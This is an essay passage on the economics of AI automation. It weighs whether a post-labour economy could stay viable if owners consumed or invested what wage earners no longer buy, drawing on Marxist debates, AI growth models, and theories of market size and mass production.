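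An invented example shows how either of two outcomes can last. Each firm in a region sells 100 to clients outside it. A team costs 60, and its members spend 50 of that on local services. A firm with a team pays a tenth of its sales in AI fees, and one without a team pays six-tenths. If every firm keeps its team, the teams' spending raises each firm's sales to 150, and each earns 135 − 60 = 75. A firm that dismissed its team alone would earn only 60. If every firm has automated, each sells 100 and earns 40, while a firm that rebuilt its team alone would earn 90 − 60 = 30. No firm gains by changing course alone in either case, although all of them earn more when they all keep their teams.

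Banerjee and Wang find that expectations can decide between the two outcomes. With the same number of surviving teams, firms rebuild if they expect local demand to grow and automate if they expect it to shrink. Local ownership of the firms does not remove the trap, because the AI fees still leave the region. Banerjee and Wang propose charging automated firms and giving the money directly to firms with teams until all the teams are back. The tax in *The AI Layoff Trap* would have to continue for as long as a firm's automation reduced its rivals' sales.

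The argument holds only if human teams improve the service enough to be worth rebuilding. It could explain why a region automated too early and stayed poor, but it would not apply once machines did the work better without people. It also depends on money leaving the region, but in the world as a whole someone receives the fees and may or may not spend them.

### How much the rich buy today

Rich households already account for a large part of US consumer spending, but estimates of their share differ by a factor of two. *Top 10% of Earners Drive a Growing Share of US Consumer Spending* (Bloomberg, September 2025) reported an estimate by Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's Analytics, that the top tenth by income accounted for 49.2% of consumer spending. Moody's Analytics later revised its method to reflect taxes, and its new figure for 2025 is 45.8% (Advisor Perspectives, 2026). Estimates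 from official sources are far lower.

| Source | Period | Top tenth's share of consumer spending |
|---|---|---|
| Moody's, before the tax adjustment | Mid-2025 | 49.2% |
| Moody's, after the tax adjustment | 2025 | 45.8% |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics survey | 2024 | 22.9% |
| Prototype official series | 2023 | 25.7% |

Horwich (2026) explains in *Have U.S. consumers gone “K-shaped”?* that Moody's estimates each income group's saving from data on financial assets and counts the rest of the group's disposable income as spending, without observing what people buy. The official survey asks households directly, but it now captures less than 60% of the spending in the national accounts, and people with the highest incomes are the least willing to answer. The prototype series uses the survey to divide the national total, so it has some of the same weaknesses.

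The economist Antoine Levy has given a good reason to think the Moody's figure is too high. According to Advisor Perspectives, he pointed out that most estimates put the top tenth's share of income after taxes and transfers between 30% and 37%. The rich save more of their income than other people, so their share of spending should be lower still. If the survey's figure is too low and Levy is right, the true share is between 23% and 37%. Zandi says he is less sure of the level than of the increase over the past 30 to 35 years.

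The increase is also disputed. In the prototype series, the top tenth's share was 26.3% in 2000, slightly higher than in 2023. Horwich reports that Dallas Fed researchers, using a variant of the Moody's method, found that the top fifth already accounted for 53% of spending by the 1990s and averaged 57% between 2020 and 2025. The research firm Pantheon Macroeconomics argues that the wealthiest households' share has stayed near 40% for 25 years, according to Axios' *NY Fed confirms economy's K-shaped dynamics* (2026).

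In June, Fortune (2026) reported Zandi's estimate that the top fifth spent 4% more after inflation in the year to the first quarter, while everyone else's spending did not grow. But in August, *The spending gap between wealthy and lower-income Americans may be narrowing* (Liebergen, 2026) reported new data suggesting a smaller gap, along with economists' warnings that borrowing might be hiding the gap's true size.

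There is better evidence that rich people spend more as their assets gain value. Axios reports that the net worth of the top 1% of earners has risen by more than 25% after inflation since 2023, and that researchers at the New York Fed worry about what a fall in financial markets would do to retail sales. That gives some support to premise 4, since automation would presumably make owners' assets more valuable. But to buy everything that American consumers buy now, the top tenth would have to spend 2.2 times as much as they do today by Moody's estimate, or 4.4 times as much by the official survey's. Most people in the top tenth are also doctors, managers, engineers and other well-paid employees rather than owners in the sense used here, and in a post-labour economy they would lose their salaries too.

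## Whether an economy can grow by producing mainly for further production

If owners do not consume everything that wage earners can no longer buy, premise 4 requires them to invest the rest. In the earlier example of an automated economy, owners who kept consuming the same share of their profits had to invest about 59 of every 100 units of output. Agrarian history has no precedent for investment on that scale. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts put investment in Britain in 1760 at less than 6% of national income, and Britain was rich for its time. Landlords also had limited use for more investment. The lord of the invented estate could have kept his 250 sacks as seed, but without more land and more families to work it, the extra seed would have added very little to the harvest.

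Machines can help to make more machines. Marxist economists argued from the 1890s to the 1920s over whether this could continue without a growing market for consumer goods.

### Marx's two departments

In the second volume of *Capital*, Marx divided the economy into two departments. Department I makes means of production, such as machines, coal and iron, and Department II makes consumer goods. *Main Concepts and Principles of Political Economy* (2023) reproduces his figures for a growing economy. In the first year, Department I produces goods worth 6,000 and Department II produces goods worth 3,000. Together they use up means of production worth 5,500 and pay 1,750 in wages, which leaves the owners 1,750.

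For the next year the owners buy means of production worth 6,000, which is all that Department I has made. They raise the wage bill to 1,900, which workers spend on consumer goods, and spend 1,100 on consumer goods themselves. Together these purchases come to 3,000, which is all that Department II has made. Everything sells, the next year's output is 9,800, and workers' consumption grows too.

### Growth with shrinking wages

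Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky, an economist in the Russian Empire, argued that an economy could grow even if workers' consumption did not. He published the argument in Russian in 1894 and in a fuller German version in 1901. He reasoned that machines need fuel, oil and repairs much as workers need bread, so when machines replace workers, demand for means of production can replace the lost demand for consumer goods. He wrote that "capitalist production creates a market for itself" as long as industries expand in the right proportions.

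A small invented example shows how this could work. Each unit of means of production yields 1.5 units of output in either department and wears out within the year. In year 1, the economy only replaces what it uses up. Better machines then let the owners halve the wage bill twice, while their own consumption stays at 10.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means of production used up | 100 | 100 | 120 |
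| Total output | 150 | 150 | 180 |
| Workers' consumption | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| Owners' consumption | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Means of production made for the next year | 100 | 120 | 160 |

All output is sold every year. Wages fall by three-quarters, yet output rises by a fifth by year 3 and reaches 240 in year 4. Tugan-Baranovsky took the idea to its limit by imagining a future in which "one single worker would keep the entire colossus of machines in motion", and coal and iron would go into producing more coal and iron until the deposits ran out. He admitted that this might sound like utter nonsense, but insisted that it was true. The Bolshevik theorist Bukharin quotes the passage at length in *Imperialism and the Accumulation of Capital* (1925).

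The arithmetic is sound, and in the 1930s the mathematician John von Neumann proved for a much more general model that an economy can expand in constant proportions while workers get only necessities and owners reinvest everything else.

### What is it all for?

In *The Accumulation of Capital*, Rosa Luxemburg objected that Tugan-Baranovsky treated arithmetic as evidence. She wrote that growth of this kind can continue for as long as ink and paper last. His only real-world evidence was that industries making means of production were growing faster than those making consumer goods. She replied that this happens wherever labour becomes more productive, and would happen even faster under socialism, where the sole aim of production would be to meet people's needs.

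The German Marxist Karl Kautsky, whom she quotes, gave the example of a shirt. A peasant household had once grown the flax and made the linen itself, but now hundreds of firms might contribute to one shirt by producing cotton, rails or steam engines. A country that specialised in rails could easily think that its industry did not need consumers.

Luxemburg went further and held that a purely capitalist economy could not grow at all. Owners would see no final buyers for the extra goods within the system, so they would have no reason to invest unless they found buyers outside it, such as peasants, colonies or governments ordering weapons. Kalecki compared her position with Tugan-Baranovsky's in a 1967 essay, reprinted in *Collected Works of Michal Kalecki* (1991), and found a mistake in hers. "Capitalists do many things as a class," he wrote, "but they certainly do not invest as a class." A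 steel company builds a new furnace because it expects a profit, whether its customers make spoons or more furnaces. On this point Kalecki sided with Tugan-Baranovsky.

*Rosa Luxemburg and Michał Kalecki* (2022) gives a more sympathetic reading of Luxemburg that brings her closer to Kalecki. It argues that she had a theory of too little investment, in which crises come from the imbalances of rapid accumulation and not simply from too little consumption.

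### The chain from coal to cloth

Bukharin thought that Luxemburg was wrong to call growth impossible, but that Tugan-Baranovsky had overlooked the ultimate purpose of machines, which is to make consumer goods. Mines supply foundries, foundries supply machine shops, and machine shops supply textile mills. A machine that replaces a weaver also makes more cloth, and someone has to buy that cloth. In the economy with one worker, Bukharin expected a "Mont Blanc" of consumer goods that the owners could never use up.

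This argument fails logically, because the owners in the scheme above direct only 20 of the 180 units in year 3 to consumer goods, so no mountain of them builds up. Bukharin saw that coal and iron might be used only to make more coal and iron, but he dismissed this as economically no different from ordering the last worker to spit at the ceiling all day. This is again an objection to the purpose of such an economy.

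Bukharin is more convincing about real machines, which have particular uses. A loom, for example, can't mine coal. If an economy has built its mines, foundries and mills to supply households, a fall in household demand also reduces demand for machines and materials, so cloth, yarn, looms, iron and coal can all be in surplus at once. The scheme avoids this only by assuming that any means of production can work in either department. Bukharin therefore gives a good reason to expect a crisis while an economy changes from supplying households to producing mainly for further production, but he does not show that the new economy would fail once it had the right machines.

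He also pointed out a contradiction. Tugan-Baranovsky had accepted elsewhere that means of production get their value from the consumer goods they help to make. By that theory, coal that never contributes to any consumer good is worth nothing. An owner might still pay for it in the hope of selling the iron made with it to another owner, but the price would then depend on every buyer expecting to find another.

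### Why such growth is fragile

Kalecki accused Tugan-Baranovsky of assuming that what may happen does happen. In Kalecki's example, the capital stock grows by 4% a year while 3% wears out, so firms' annual investment equals 7% of their capital. They keep investing at this rate because their earlier investments have been profitable. If they become a little more cautious and invest 6%, investment falls by a seventh, and under Kalecki's assumptions owners' consumption and wages fall in the same proportion. Firms now have idle equipment, so they invest even less. Nothing in the example brings the economy back to 4% growth.

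The less an economy consumes, the more exposed it is to such a change of mood. If owners cut their purchases of means of production by a tenth in year 3 of the scheme, demand would fall by 16 units, nearly as much as total consumption. The same cut in year 1 would reduce demand by 10 units, a fifth of consumption.

Kalecki thought that growth needed some outside support, and that new technology could provide it because firms that invest today expect an advantage over those that invested yesterday. Rapid progress in AI gives companies a strong reason to keep buying chips, because a rival with newer ones can undercut them. But Kalecki warned that innovation does not guarantee enough investment to keep all equipment in use.

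A state can avoid the problem by ordering the investment itself. The economist Abram Bergson estimated that household consumption in the Soviet Union fell from about four-fifths of output in 1928 to little more than half in 1937. Heavy industry grew very fast, and millions of people starved in 1932 and 1933. In China, households have consumed about 40% of output or less for most of the past twenty years, while investment has taken about 40% or more. Chinese consumption still rose quickly in absolute terms, so China is a much weaker precedent than the Soviet Union for growth with a shrinking consumer market.

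Soviet growth eventually slowed. William Easterly and Stanley Fischer argued in 1995 that substituting machines for workers had been unusually hard in Soviet industry, so each additional machine added less output than the last. This limit would disappear if machines needed no workers.

### When machines can copy themselves

The survey *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023; published in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026) concludes that fully automating production would greatly raise the growth rate and reduce labour's share of income, because machines could then replicate themselves. Automating research as well would speed up this change, but automating research alone might not cause it.

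A textbook formula shows why. If each unit of machines makes A units of output a year, owners reinvest a share s of it, and a fraction d of the machines wears out, the stock of machines grows at the rate

g = sA − d

Suppose 100 machines make output worth 30 machines each year, and 5 of them wear out. The stock of machines grows by 10% a year if owners reinvest half of the output, and by 22% if they reinvest nine-tenths. In an economy that needs workers, output per machine falls as machines become more plentiful relative to people, so growth from investment alone slows towards zero. With full automation, output per machine can stay constant, at least until land, energy or minerals run short.

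Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, studies an economy in which computing power is the resource that grows. Restrepo, who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, assumes that AI can do all valuable work if it has enough computing power. Some work, such as producing energy, is a bottleneck, meaning that the economy can't keep growing unless it gets more of that work or the work becomes ever more valuable. Other work, such as crafts or hospitality, may be supplementary, and AI may leave it to people. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, output ends up as

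Y = A(Q + H)

Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power needed to do everything human workers do, and A is output per unit of computing power. Q keeps growing but H does not. Output growth therefore approaches the growth rate of computing power, and labour's share of income, H/(Q + H), falls towards zero. Growth is faster if AI also does science. If 1% more computing power for research eventually raises A by 0.5%, output grows by 30% a year when computing power grows by 20%.

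Total wages in this economy approach A × H, the value of the computing power that workers save, rather than falling to zero. Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AI. If they earned less, moving a few of them to a zone without AI, where they would produce what they used to, would raise total output. A competitive market would already have made any such improvement.

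The argument fails if people also need land or energy, because the zone would have to outbid AI companies for them. In that case, Restrepo shows only that the combined total of wages and returns to land and other scarce resources does not fall, so a worker who owns no land could still end up worse off. Trammell and Korinek likewise find that wages may rise or fall, depending partly on how much natural resources matter.

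Restrepo's model leaves the question of demand open. It assumes a growth rate for computing power, so nobody in the model has to decide whether more chips are worth buying.

### Who pays for the machines

Automation might run short of money before it was complete. Workers save part of their wages, and firms use some of those savings to invest. Automation that reduces wages also reduces this source of funds. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, define "breakaway" as the point at which automation no longer needs workers' savings. They treat AI systems and robots that do people's tasks as "artificial labour", which works like labour but which owners can buy and accumulate like capital. The test is whether the following surplus is at least zero:

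B = σₖYₖ + σₐYₐ − T

Yₖ is the income from physical capital and Yₐ the income from artificial labour. The owners save shares σₖ and σₐ of these incomes. T is the cost of maintaining all the equipment and AI while automating more tasks at a required pace.

An economy can move closer to breakaway even when automation reduces output. In the invented figures below, owners save 40% of their income and workers save 10% of theirs.

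| | Before | After more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 98 |
| Income from physical capital | 30 | 29 |
| Income from artificial labour | 20 | 35 |
| Wages | 50 | 34 |
| Owners' saving | 20 | 25.6 |
| Workers' saving | 5 | 3.4 |
| Cost of continuing to automate | 24 | 25 |

At first the owners are 4 short of the cost and depend on workers' savings. Afterwards, much of the income has moved from workers to owners, so the owners can pay the whole cost themselves even though output is lower. Output can fall in the model if artificial labour is still scarce or weak compared with the people it replaces. Edhan and Hellman take the minimum pace of automation as given, so they don't explain why firms would automate in that case.

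An economy can also lose breakaway after reaching it. In the benchmark, automating further tasks at the same pace costs five times as much when machines already do 90% of tasks as when they do half. To sustain breakaway, owners' savings have to grow at least as fast as this cost, unless the required pace of automation slows.

Wages can hold up under breakaway. If the set of automated tasks stays fixed, more artificial labour raises total wages when the elasticity of substitution between it and people, a measure of how easily one can replace the other, is below 1 divided by physical capital's share of income. Above that threshold, it lowers them. If capital's share is one-third, the threshold is 3. As machines take over nearly all tasks, total wages hold up only if people become productive enough in the remaining tasks, or other investment raises the value of their work enough, to make up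 for the tasks they lose.

Jobs may disappear more slowly than tasks at first, then quickly. Edhan and Hellman assume that a person keeps a job until machines can do all of its core tasks. If every job has ten core tasks, spread at random, people still fill 65% of jobs when machines do 90% of tasks, but fewer than 10% when machines do 99%. Average pay in the remaining jobs may even rise while total wages fall towards zero. Such an economy would have a few well-paid workers and hardly any mass purchasing power.

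The condition for breakaway concerns funding. In the model, whatever owners save for automation is invested in it, but Kalecki questioned this step from saving to investment. If, as his identity implies, owners' own spending creates their profits, then owners as a group cannot run out of profits to invest, but they can still decide that another data centre isn't worth building.

### High investment without growth

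Investing a large share of output does not guarantee growth either. Bayraktar shows this in the scenario where automation harms most households. The amounts below are in the model's own units. The automation index runs upwards from 0 and is not a share of jobs.

| | No automation | Index at 0.50 | Index at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1.399 | 1.103 | 0.851 |
| Household consumption | 1.246 | 0.636 | 0.269 |
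| Replacement investment | 0.152 | 0.381 | 0.421 |
| Stock of capital | 2.540 | 2.062 | 1.476 |

Consumption falls from 89% of output to 32%, and replacement investment rises from 11% to 49%. Most of the rest goes to the costs of automation and payments to owners outside the household sector. This economy resembles Tugan-Baranovsky's only superficially, because its stock of capital shrinks. Automation makes existing equipment obsolete faster, raising the share that has to be replaced each year from 6% to 28.5%, so firms spend more and more on equipment to maintain a smaller stock.

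Bayraktar warns against blaming this result on weak demand alone, because the scenario also assumes that workers find it harder to gain skills. At the automation level that firms choose, consumption is 0.609, but it would be 1.162 if AI helped workers to gain skills. In the more favourable scenario, automation raises capital from 2.540 to 4.144 and consumption from 1.246 to 1.474, but consumption by low-skilled households with little wealth still falls from 0.844 to 0.702.

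### What the investment could be for

Owners might invest heavily now in order to consume more later. In the example with 100 machines, owners who reinvest nine-tenths of output consume only 3 units a year at first, while those who reinvest half consume 15. The first group's machines multiply faster, so after about sixteen years it consumes more than the second. But this only postpones the problem, because the owners must still eventually find enough for a few people to consume.

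The desire for status and power has no such natural limit, since the owner of the second-largest fortune can always want the largest. This rivalry supports growth when owners compete by building things, but buying an existing island or a rival's shares does not add to demand.

States compete in a similar way when they arm against one another. Weapons use up output without adding to the next year's. If the state took 40 of the 160 units of means of production in year 3 of the scheme and turned them into weapons, output in year 4 would be 180 instead of 240, and growth would stop.

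Firms run by AI might also become the main buyers. Mao argues in *Beyond AI Taking Jobs* that this would not require superintelligence and could happen gradually. The warning signs would be high unemployment and low inflation despite strong growth, a fall in household consumption as a share of output, and rising profits from sales to other businesses. Those sales can be misleading, though, because many would be of inputs to what the buyers sell, such as an AI model that a bank rents. AI-run firms could replace household demand only by buying equipment, buildings and other things that expand their capacity, or by consuming for some purpose of their own.

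Competition might lead firms to expand even if nobody had planned it. Suppose two equally large firms earn 20% a year on their capital. One reinvests everything, and the other pays half its profits to its shareholders. After twenty years, the first firm has about 85% of their combined capital. Firms that keep reinvesting could eventually own most of the economy, whatever their reasons.

But that 20% return depends on sales, and in an economy with few consumers, most of those sales would be to other expanding firms. If many firms cut back at once, returns would fall for all of them, as in Kalecki's example. An AI-run firm whose goal was to expand regardless of profit would keep buying for as long as it could pay.

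## Whether mass production needs mass markets

Kalecki's equation gives the same result whether 500 people do the spending or 5 million, but the number of customers matters to a factory because setting up production costs the same however many units it sells. The more customers share this fixed cost, the less each of them has to pay.

The most serious historical objection to premise 4 is that no agrarian society industrialised by selling only to landowners and courts, although they kept masons, tailors and jewellers in work for centuries. An automated economy with few customers might likewise keep running but stop making many of the cheap, standardised goods that factories produce.

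### Workshops and factories

*Income Distribution, Market Size, and Industrialization* (Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny, 1988) explains how a shortage of customers can prevent industrialisation even when total spending is high. In its model, people buy food until they have enough, then buy one unit of each manufactured good in order of need. A richer person therefore buys everything a poorer person buys, plus some less necessary goods.

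A workshop needs a days of labour to make one unit of a good by hand. A factory needs only one day per unit, but setting it up takes another C days. Workshops compete with one another and sell at cost, so the factory cannot charge more than a days' wages. It earns a − 1 on each unit and breaks even when it sells

N* = C / (a − 1)

units. Each customer buys one unit, so N* is also the number of customers it needs.

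If C is 1,000 and a is 1.5, the factory needs 2,000 customers to break even. With only 500 rich customers, it would earn 250 towards C and lose the other 750, so nobody builds it. Making the 500 richer doesn't help, because they would spend the extra money on more kinds of goods, and each of those would also have only 500 customers.

Two hypothetical countries each spend 30,000 days' wages a year on manufactured goods, which sell for 1.5 days' wages per unit. In the first, 500 rich households each buy one unit of 40 kinds of goods. In the second, 4,000 households each buy one unit of 5 kinds. Both countries therefore buy 20,000 units. The first country's workshops use 30,000 days of labour to make them, while the second country's factories use 5,000 days to set up and 20,000 to run. Although demand is sufficient to sell all the goods in both countries, the first uses a fifth more labour to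 make the same number.

In the model, the range of goods that factories make depends on the income of the N*th richest person, here the 2,000th, because any good that this person can't afford has too few customers. Moving income from the very rich to a middle class therefore increases factory production. But complete equality can prevent industrialisation if the country is so poor that everyone spends all their income on food.

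In the model, someone has already invented the factory. Rome had tens of millions of people who could buy a few standardised pots and clothes, but it did not industrialise, so a mass market alone cannot be enough.

### Tobacco, coffee and rifles

Murphy and colleagues' clearest example is Colombia, where two export booms had very different results. Tobacco exports boomed in the 1850s and 1860s. In Ralph Harbison's account, which they follow, tobacco grew on large plantations, and the few owners spent the proceeds on imported luxuries and on travel and education abroad. Colombian craftsmen lost business, and no other domestic industry grew enough to make up for it. Coffee boomed from about 1880 to 1915. It grew on small family farms, the families bought everyday goods that Colombian factories could make, and industry spread much further than it had during the tobacco boom.

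Later research makes the contrast less neat. *Exports and Economic Development in Colombia* (Ocampo and Colmenares, 2017) cites a finding that 57% of tobacco farmers in 1833 planted 6,000 bushes or fewer, so many growers were not plantation owners, at least before the boom. It also gives other reasons for the rise of textile mills in Antioquia, a leading coffee region: water power, the cheap labour of women and children, and tariffs and transport costs that kept out foreign cloth. But it reports that country people still accounted for much of the region's demand for industrial goods in 1953, as Harbison's account would suggest.

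Coffee may even have held back industry in the places that grew it. Uribe-Castro (2020), in *Caffeinated Development and Other Essays in Latin American Economic History*, compared coffee counties with similar counties that grew little or none. The two groups had about the same amount of manufacturing in 1912, but by 1973 the coffee counties had less. Uribe-Castro attributes the difference mainly to schooling, because picking coffee gave children a reason to leave school early. *Mestizaje colonial y sus consecuencias para el capital humano y la industrialización* also attributes regional differences in Colombian industry to education. These findings suggest that customers were only one of several things Colombian industry needed. Neither refutes Harbison, since coffee growers could have bought cloth from a factory in another county.

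Murphy and colleagues also compare American and English manufactures around 1851, when London held its Great Exhibition. English craftsmen made fine goods for an upper class that cared about quality. American firms made plain, standardised goods such as rifles, cutlery and timber-frame houses for large numbers of fairly prosperous farmers. The exhibition's catalogue attributed the American style to the absence of great fortunes and described the goods as suited to "the wants of a whole people". That description fits the free states better than the South, which had more than three million enslaved people.

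The comparison is weaker than it looks. Federal armouries, whose customer was the government, did much of the early work on making rifles from interchangeable parts. England was also the world's most industrialised country in 1851, despite its inequality. Its cotton mills were the largest example of mass production anywhere, and they sold more than half their output abroad.

### Exports as a substitute for customers at home

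A country can make up for a small home market by exporting. Exports also pay for foreign machines, which lowers the fixed cost of a factory if the country could not build them as cheaply itself. Murphy and colleagues think this helped the fast-growing economies of East Asia.

Goldberg and Reed (2023), in *Demand-Side Constraints in Development*, tested the importance of market size by looking in recent data for five-year periods in which the share of a country's people living on less than $1.90 a day fell continuously. They estimate that a country needs a market of 325 million people to achieve such a fall if everyone in it is poorer than the global middle class, which they define as people living on $11 to $110 a day. A larger middle class reduces the number needed. For the average country in their data, a 10 percent increase in the middle-class share has the same effect as adding 50 million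 people to the market.

Trade agreements can also enlarge the market. Goldberg and Reed estimate that without them, the average resident of a low-income or lower-middle-income country in 2011–15 would have lived in a market too small for sustained poverty reduction. They contrast India, which grew quickly without relying mainly on exports, with Nigeria, which has many people and a lot of oil but has not reduced poverty in a lasting way. Murphy and colleagues had already described how Nigeria's oil boom raised the value of its currency and reduced exports of crops, whose proceeds had reached many more people than the oil money did.

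In a comment published with Goldberg and Reed's paper, Dani Rodrik (2023) doubts that market size is the main obstacle. He points out that Mauritius, Costa Rica, South Korea and Taiwan developed in the 1960s and 1970s, before most of the trade agreements that Goldberg and Reed count. Most such countries exported a great deal, but reforms at home may have made that possible. Ethiopia is harder to reconcile with Goldberg and Reed's argument, because it grew quickly and reduced poverty after 2000 with few trade agreements and outside the World Trade Organization. Opening to trade can also shrink a country's factories by exposing them to stronger competitors, as happened to many manufacturers when China joined the world market.

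Even if Goldberg and Reed are right, exports can't provide customers for an automated world economy. Automation may also deprive poor countries of export markets much sooner, because many of them compete on cheap labour. In labour-intensive manufacturing, the share of trade that depended on large differences in labour costs fell from 55% in 2005 to 43% in 2017, according to research that Goldberg and Reed cite.

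### Owners who need a middle class and owners who do not

Saint-Paul (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy*, uses a similar model to ask what happens when AI replaces skilled staff. In this version, a factory's fixed cost is the pay of the skilled people who run it, such as managers and engineers. They can also afford goods further up the list than unskilled workers can. A firm that replaces its skilled staff with AI saves nearly the whole fixed cost. But when every firm does so, skills lose their value, everyone earns the unskilled wage, and some goods lose all their customers.

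The state can restore some of that demand by taxing factory profits at a rate t and paying everyone an equal basic income. If w is the unskilled wage, h the cost of making a good by hand and f the cost of making it in a factory, the number of kinds of goods each worker can buy is

n = w / (h(1 − t) + ft)

Factories charge h, the workshop price, and earn h − f on each sale before tax. Suppose w is 100, h is 10 and f is 2.

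| | No tax | Tax of 62.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Worker's income, including basic income | 100 | 200 |
| Kinds of goods each worker buys | 10 | 20 |
| After-tax profit per worker on each of goods 1 to 10 | 8 | 3 |
| After-tax profit per worker on each of goods 11 to 20 | 0 | 3 |
| Total after-tax profit per worker | 80 | 60 |

Makers of necessities, such as bread, lose from the tax because workers could already afford their goods. Makers of goods 11 to 20 gain because they would otherwise have no customers. Owners as a whole lose 20 per worker.

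Saint-Paul then considers which owners' preferences would decide the policy. A single owner in control would set the tax just high enough for workers to afford that owner's product. The maker of good 20 would choose 62.5%, and the maker of bread would choose zero. But if a weak state could collect no more than 40%, workers could afford fewer than 15 kinds of goods. The maker of good 20 would then prefer to restrict AI, so that firms had to keep paying skilled people who could buy the product. When the state can tax enough, this owner usually does better with the basic income, because it creates customers at a lower cost than employing people whose work AI could do.

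The result is different if owners compete by paying politicians. The politician chooses the policy that attracts the largest total payment. This is AI without redistribution, because it gives owners the largest total profit. Makers of necessities outbid other owners, and factories end up making only what unskilled workers can afford. But if makers of necessities expect popular pressure to force high taxes once AI arrives, they pay to keep AI out. Saint-Paul also finds that the politician may keep AI out if owners value staying in business for its own sake, since many more firms survive without it.

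These results contain no estimates from real economies, and two assumptions limit how far they apply to premise 4. Saint-Paul assumes that there are too few owners for their purchases to support a factory, which rules out an economy that sells to owners. People in the model also still earn an unskilled wage, so it covers the loss of skilled jobs but not a post-labour economy. If people had no wages, the maker of bread would lose its customers too, and would have the same reason to want a basic income as the maker of good 20.

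In a companion paper, *The Educated Class and the Fragility of Consumer Society* (Saint-Paul, 2025), mass production and the middle class support each other. Factories need skilled staff, and the staff's spending lets more factories break even. The same economy can therefore settle with many factories and a large middle class or with few of both. It can settle either way only within a fairly narrow range. In the paper's numerical example, unskilled income has to be between about 1.57 and 1.79 times the price of a handmade good. A collapse also tends to reverse itself, because people stop acquiring skills, skills become scarce, and their price rises again. AI would remove this route to recovery if it could supply the missing skills.

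### Cheaper goods or new luxuries

In Murphy and colleagues' model, competition from workshops limits what a factory can charge. An inventor whose product no workshop can copy doesn't face that limit, so sales to a few rich customers may be enough to pay for the invention. *Income Distribution and Demand-Induced Innovations* (Foellmi and Zweimüller, 2006) builds this into a model of growth. More inequality lets an inventor charge the rich a higher price but delays the day when everyone else can afford the product. The higher price matters more in their model, because the inventor sells to the rich first and money that comes sooner is worth more. Inequality therefore encourages innovation, as long as inventors have enough freedom to set prices. They also find that, where inequality is low, redistribution from poor to rich can leave everyone better off in the long run.

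That model treats all innovations as new products. *The Macroeconomics of Model T* (Foellmi, Wuergler and Zweimüller, 2009) adds a second kind, which makes an existing luxury simpler and cheaper. When Ford introduced the Model T in 1908, about 1% of American households had a car. By 1924 half did. Ford made more than 15 million Model Ts before production ended in 1927. A home refrigerator cost about $700 in 1922, more than a Model T. Only about 1% of households had one in 1925, but 75% did by 1948.

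In this model, inequality gives inventors more reason to create luxuries and less reason to create cheap versions of them. Inequality speeds up growth if progress comes mainly from new products, but slows it if progress comes mainly from cheaper production. When each kind of innovation makes the other more valuable, growth is fastest at a level of inequality somewhere between the extremes. Foellmi and colleagues note that Japan after the Second World War had less concentrated incomes than the United States and directed more of its research towards production methods. They call this evidence suggestive, but Japan also differed from the United States in many other ways.

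Price data from American shops are better evidence that innovation follows spending. *The Unequal Gains from Product Innovations* (Jaravel, 2019) reports that retail prices rose about 0.66 percentage points a year faster for the poorest fifth of households than for the richest fifth between 2004 and 2015. The gap was smaller, about 0.37 points, across everything households buy. According to Equitable Growth's *Inflation inequality in the United States is due to imbalanced product innovation*, rising inequality enlarged the market for goods such as organic produce and craft drinks. Firms introduced new products for that market, and competition held down the prices of existing ones.

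An economy that sold to a few owners could therefore keep inventing things, but engineers would have little reason to design a cheaper car and good reason to design a better yacht. People outside the owning class would lose what they buy now, and luxuries would also stop becoming ordinary goods that they could buy later.

### How automation could lower the number of customers needed

Automation may also make the objection less important by reducing fixed costs. AI can already do some of the design, accounting and engineering that a factory needs before it sells anything. The table applies the break-even formula to a market of 500 customers.

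| Fixed cost, C | Cost by hand relative to factory, a | Customers needed | Profit or loss with 500 customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 2,000 | −750 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 200 | +150 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 1,000 | −50 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 334 | +500 |

Cutting the fixed cost to 100 makes the factory profitable. In the third row, automation also improves workshops, for example because a robot can make a single chair almost as cheaply as a production line can. The factory loses money again, but this hardly matters to customers, who pay only 10% more for a workshop chair than a factory would spend to make one.

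Flexible production can have a similar effect. Suppose a factory with a fixed cost of 1,000 can switch freely between 50 products. Each product then has to cover only 20 of that cost, so at a = 1.5 it needs 40 customers instead of 2,000. This works for furniture or clothes, which the same robots could make in many designs, but less well for products that each need their own research or specialised equipment.

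The formula also assumes that each customer buys one unit, which is the only reason it counts customers. A firm that orders 2,000 identical motors is worth as much to the motor factory as 2,000 households that buy one each. The Portsmouth block mills had a single customer, the Royal Navy, and by 1808 they used special-purpose machines to make about 130,000 pulley blocks a year. Armies likewise bought standardised uniforms and rifles long before most soldiers' families could afford many factory-made goods.

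An economy that invested most of its output would place many orders of this kind. Robots need motors, and data centres need chips by the hundred thousand. The growth that Tugan-Baranovsky imagined, in which machines make more machines, would therefore suit mass production well. The historical objection is much stronger against an economy that depends on luxury consumption, because an owner wants only one or two yachts and probably wants them to differ from other people's.

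But households have sometimes paid for the early versions of machines that industry later needed. Nvidia developed its graphics chips mainly for people who played video games, and researchers later found that the same chips were good at training AI. Industry now buys enough chips to support their development without gamers. But if households had little to spend, a future technology that would have started as a toy or a household gadget might never be developed enough for industry to use it.

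### What would still need many buyers

Even with advanced automation, some products need very large sales because their fixed costs are very high and workshop-made substitutes are poor. A leading AI model, for example, is expensive to train but cheap to run as another copy, so its developer has to spread the training cost over a great deal of use. That use need not come from many people, because a few owners could run thousands of companies with the same model.

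Chips are similar. A factory for the most advanced chips costs more than $20 billion. If it earned $10,000 on each chip after running costs, it would have to sell more than two million chips to recover that. The owners of a few data centres could buy that many, but they would do so only while they were expanding. A fall in investment would therefore hurt chip makers more in an economy where households no longer bought phones and computers.

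New drugs depend more directly on the number of people who can pay. Suppose a drug costs $1 billion to develop and almost nothing to make. Ten million patients could cover the cost at $100 each. If only 100,000 owners and family members could pay, a disease that affects one person in 1,000 would have 100 paying patients, and each would need to pay $10 million. For a disease that affects one in 10,000, the price would be $100 million.

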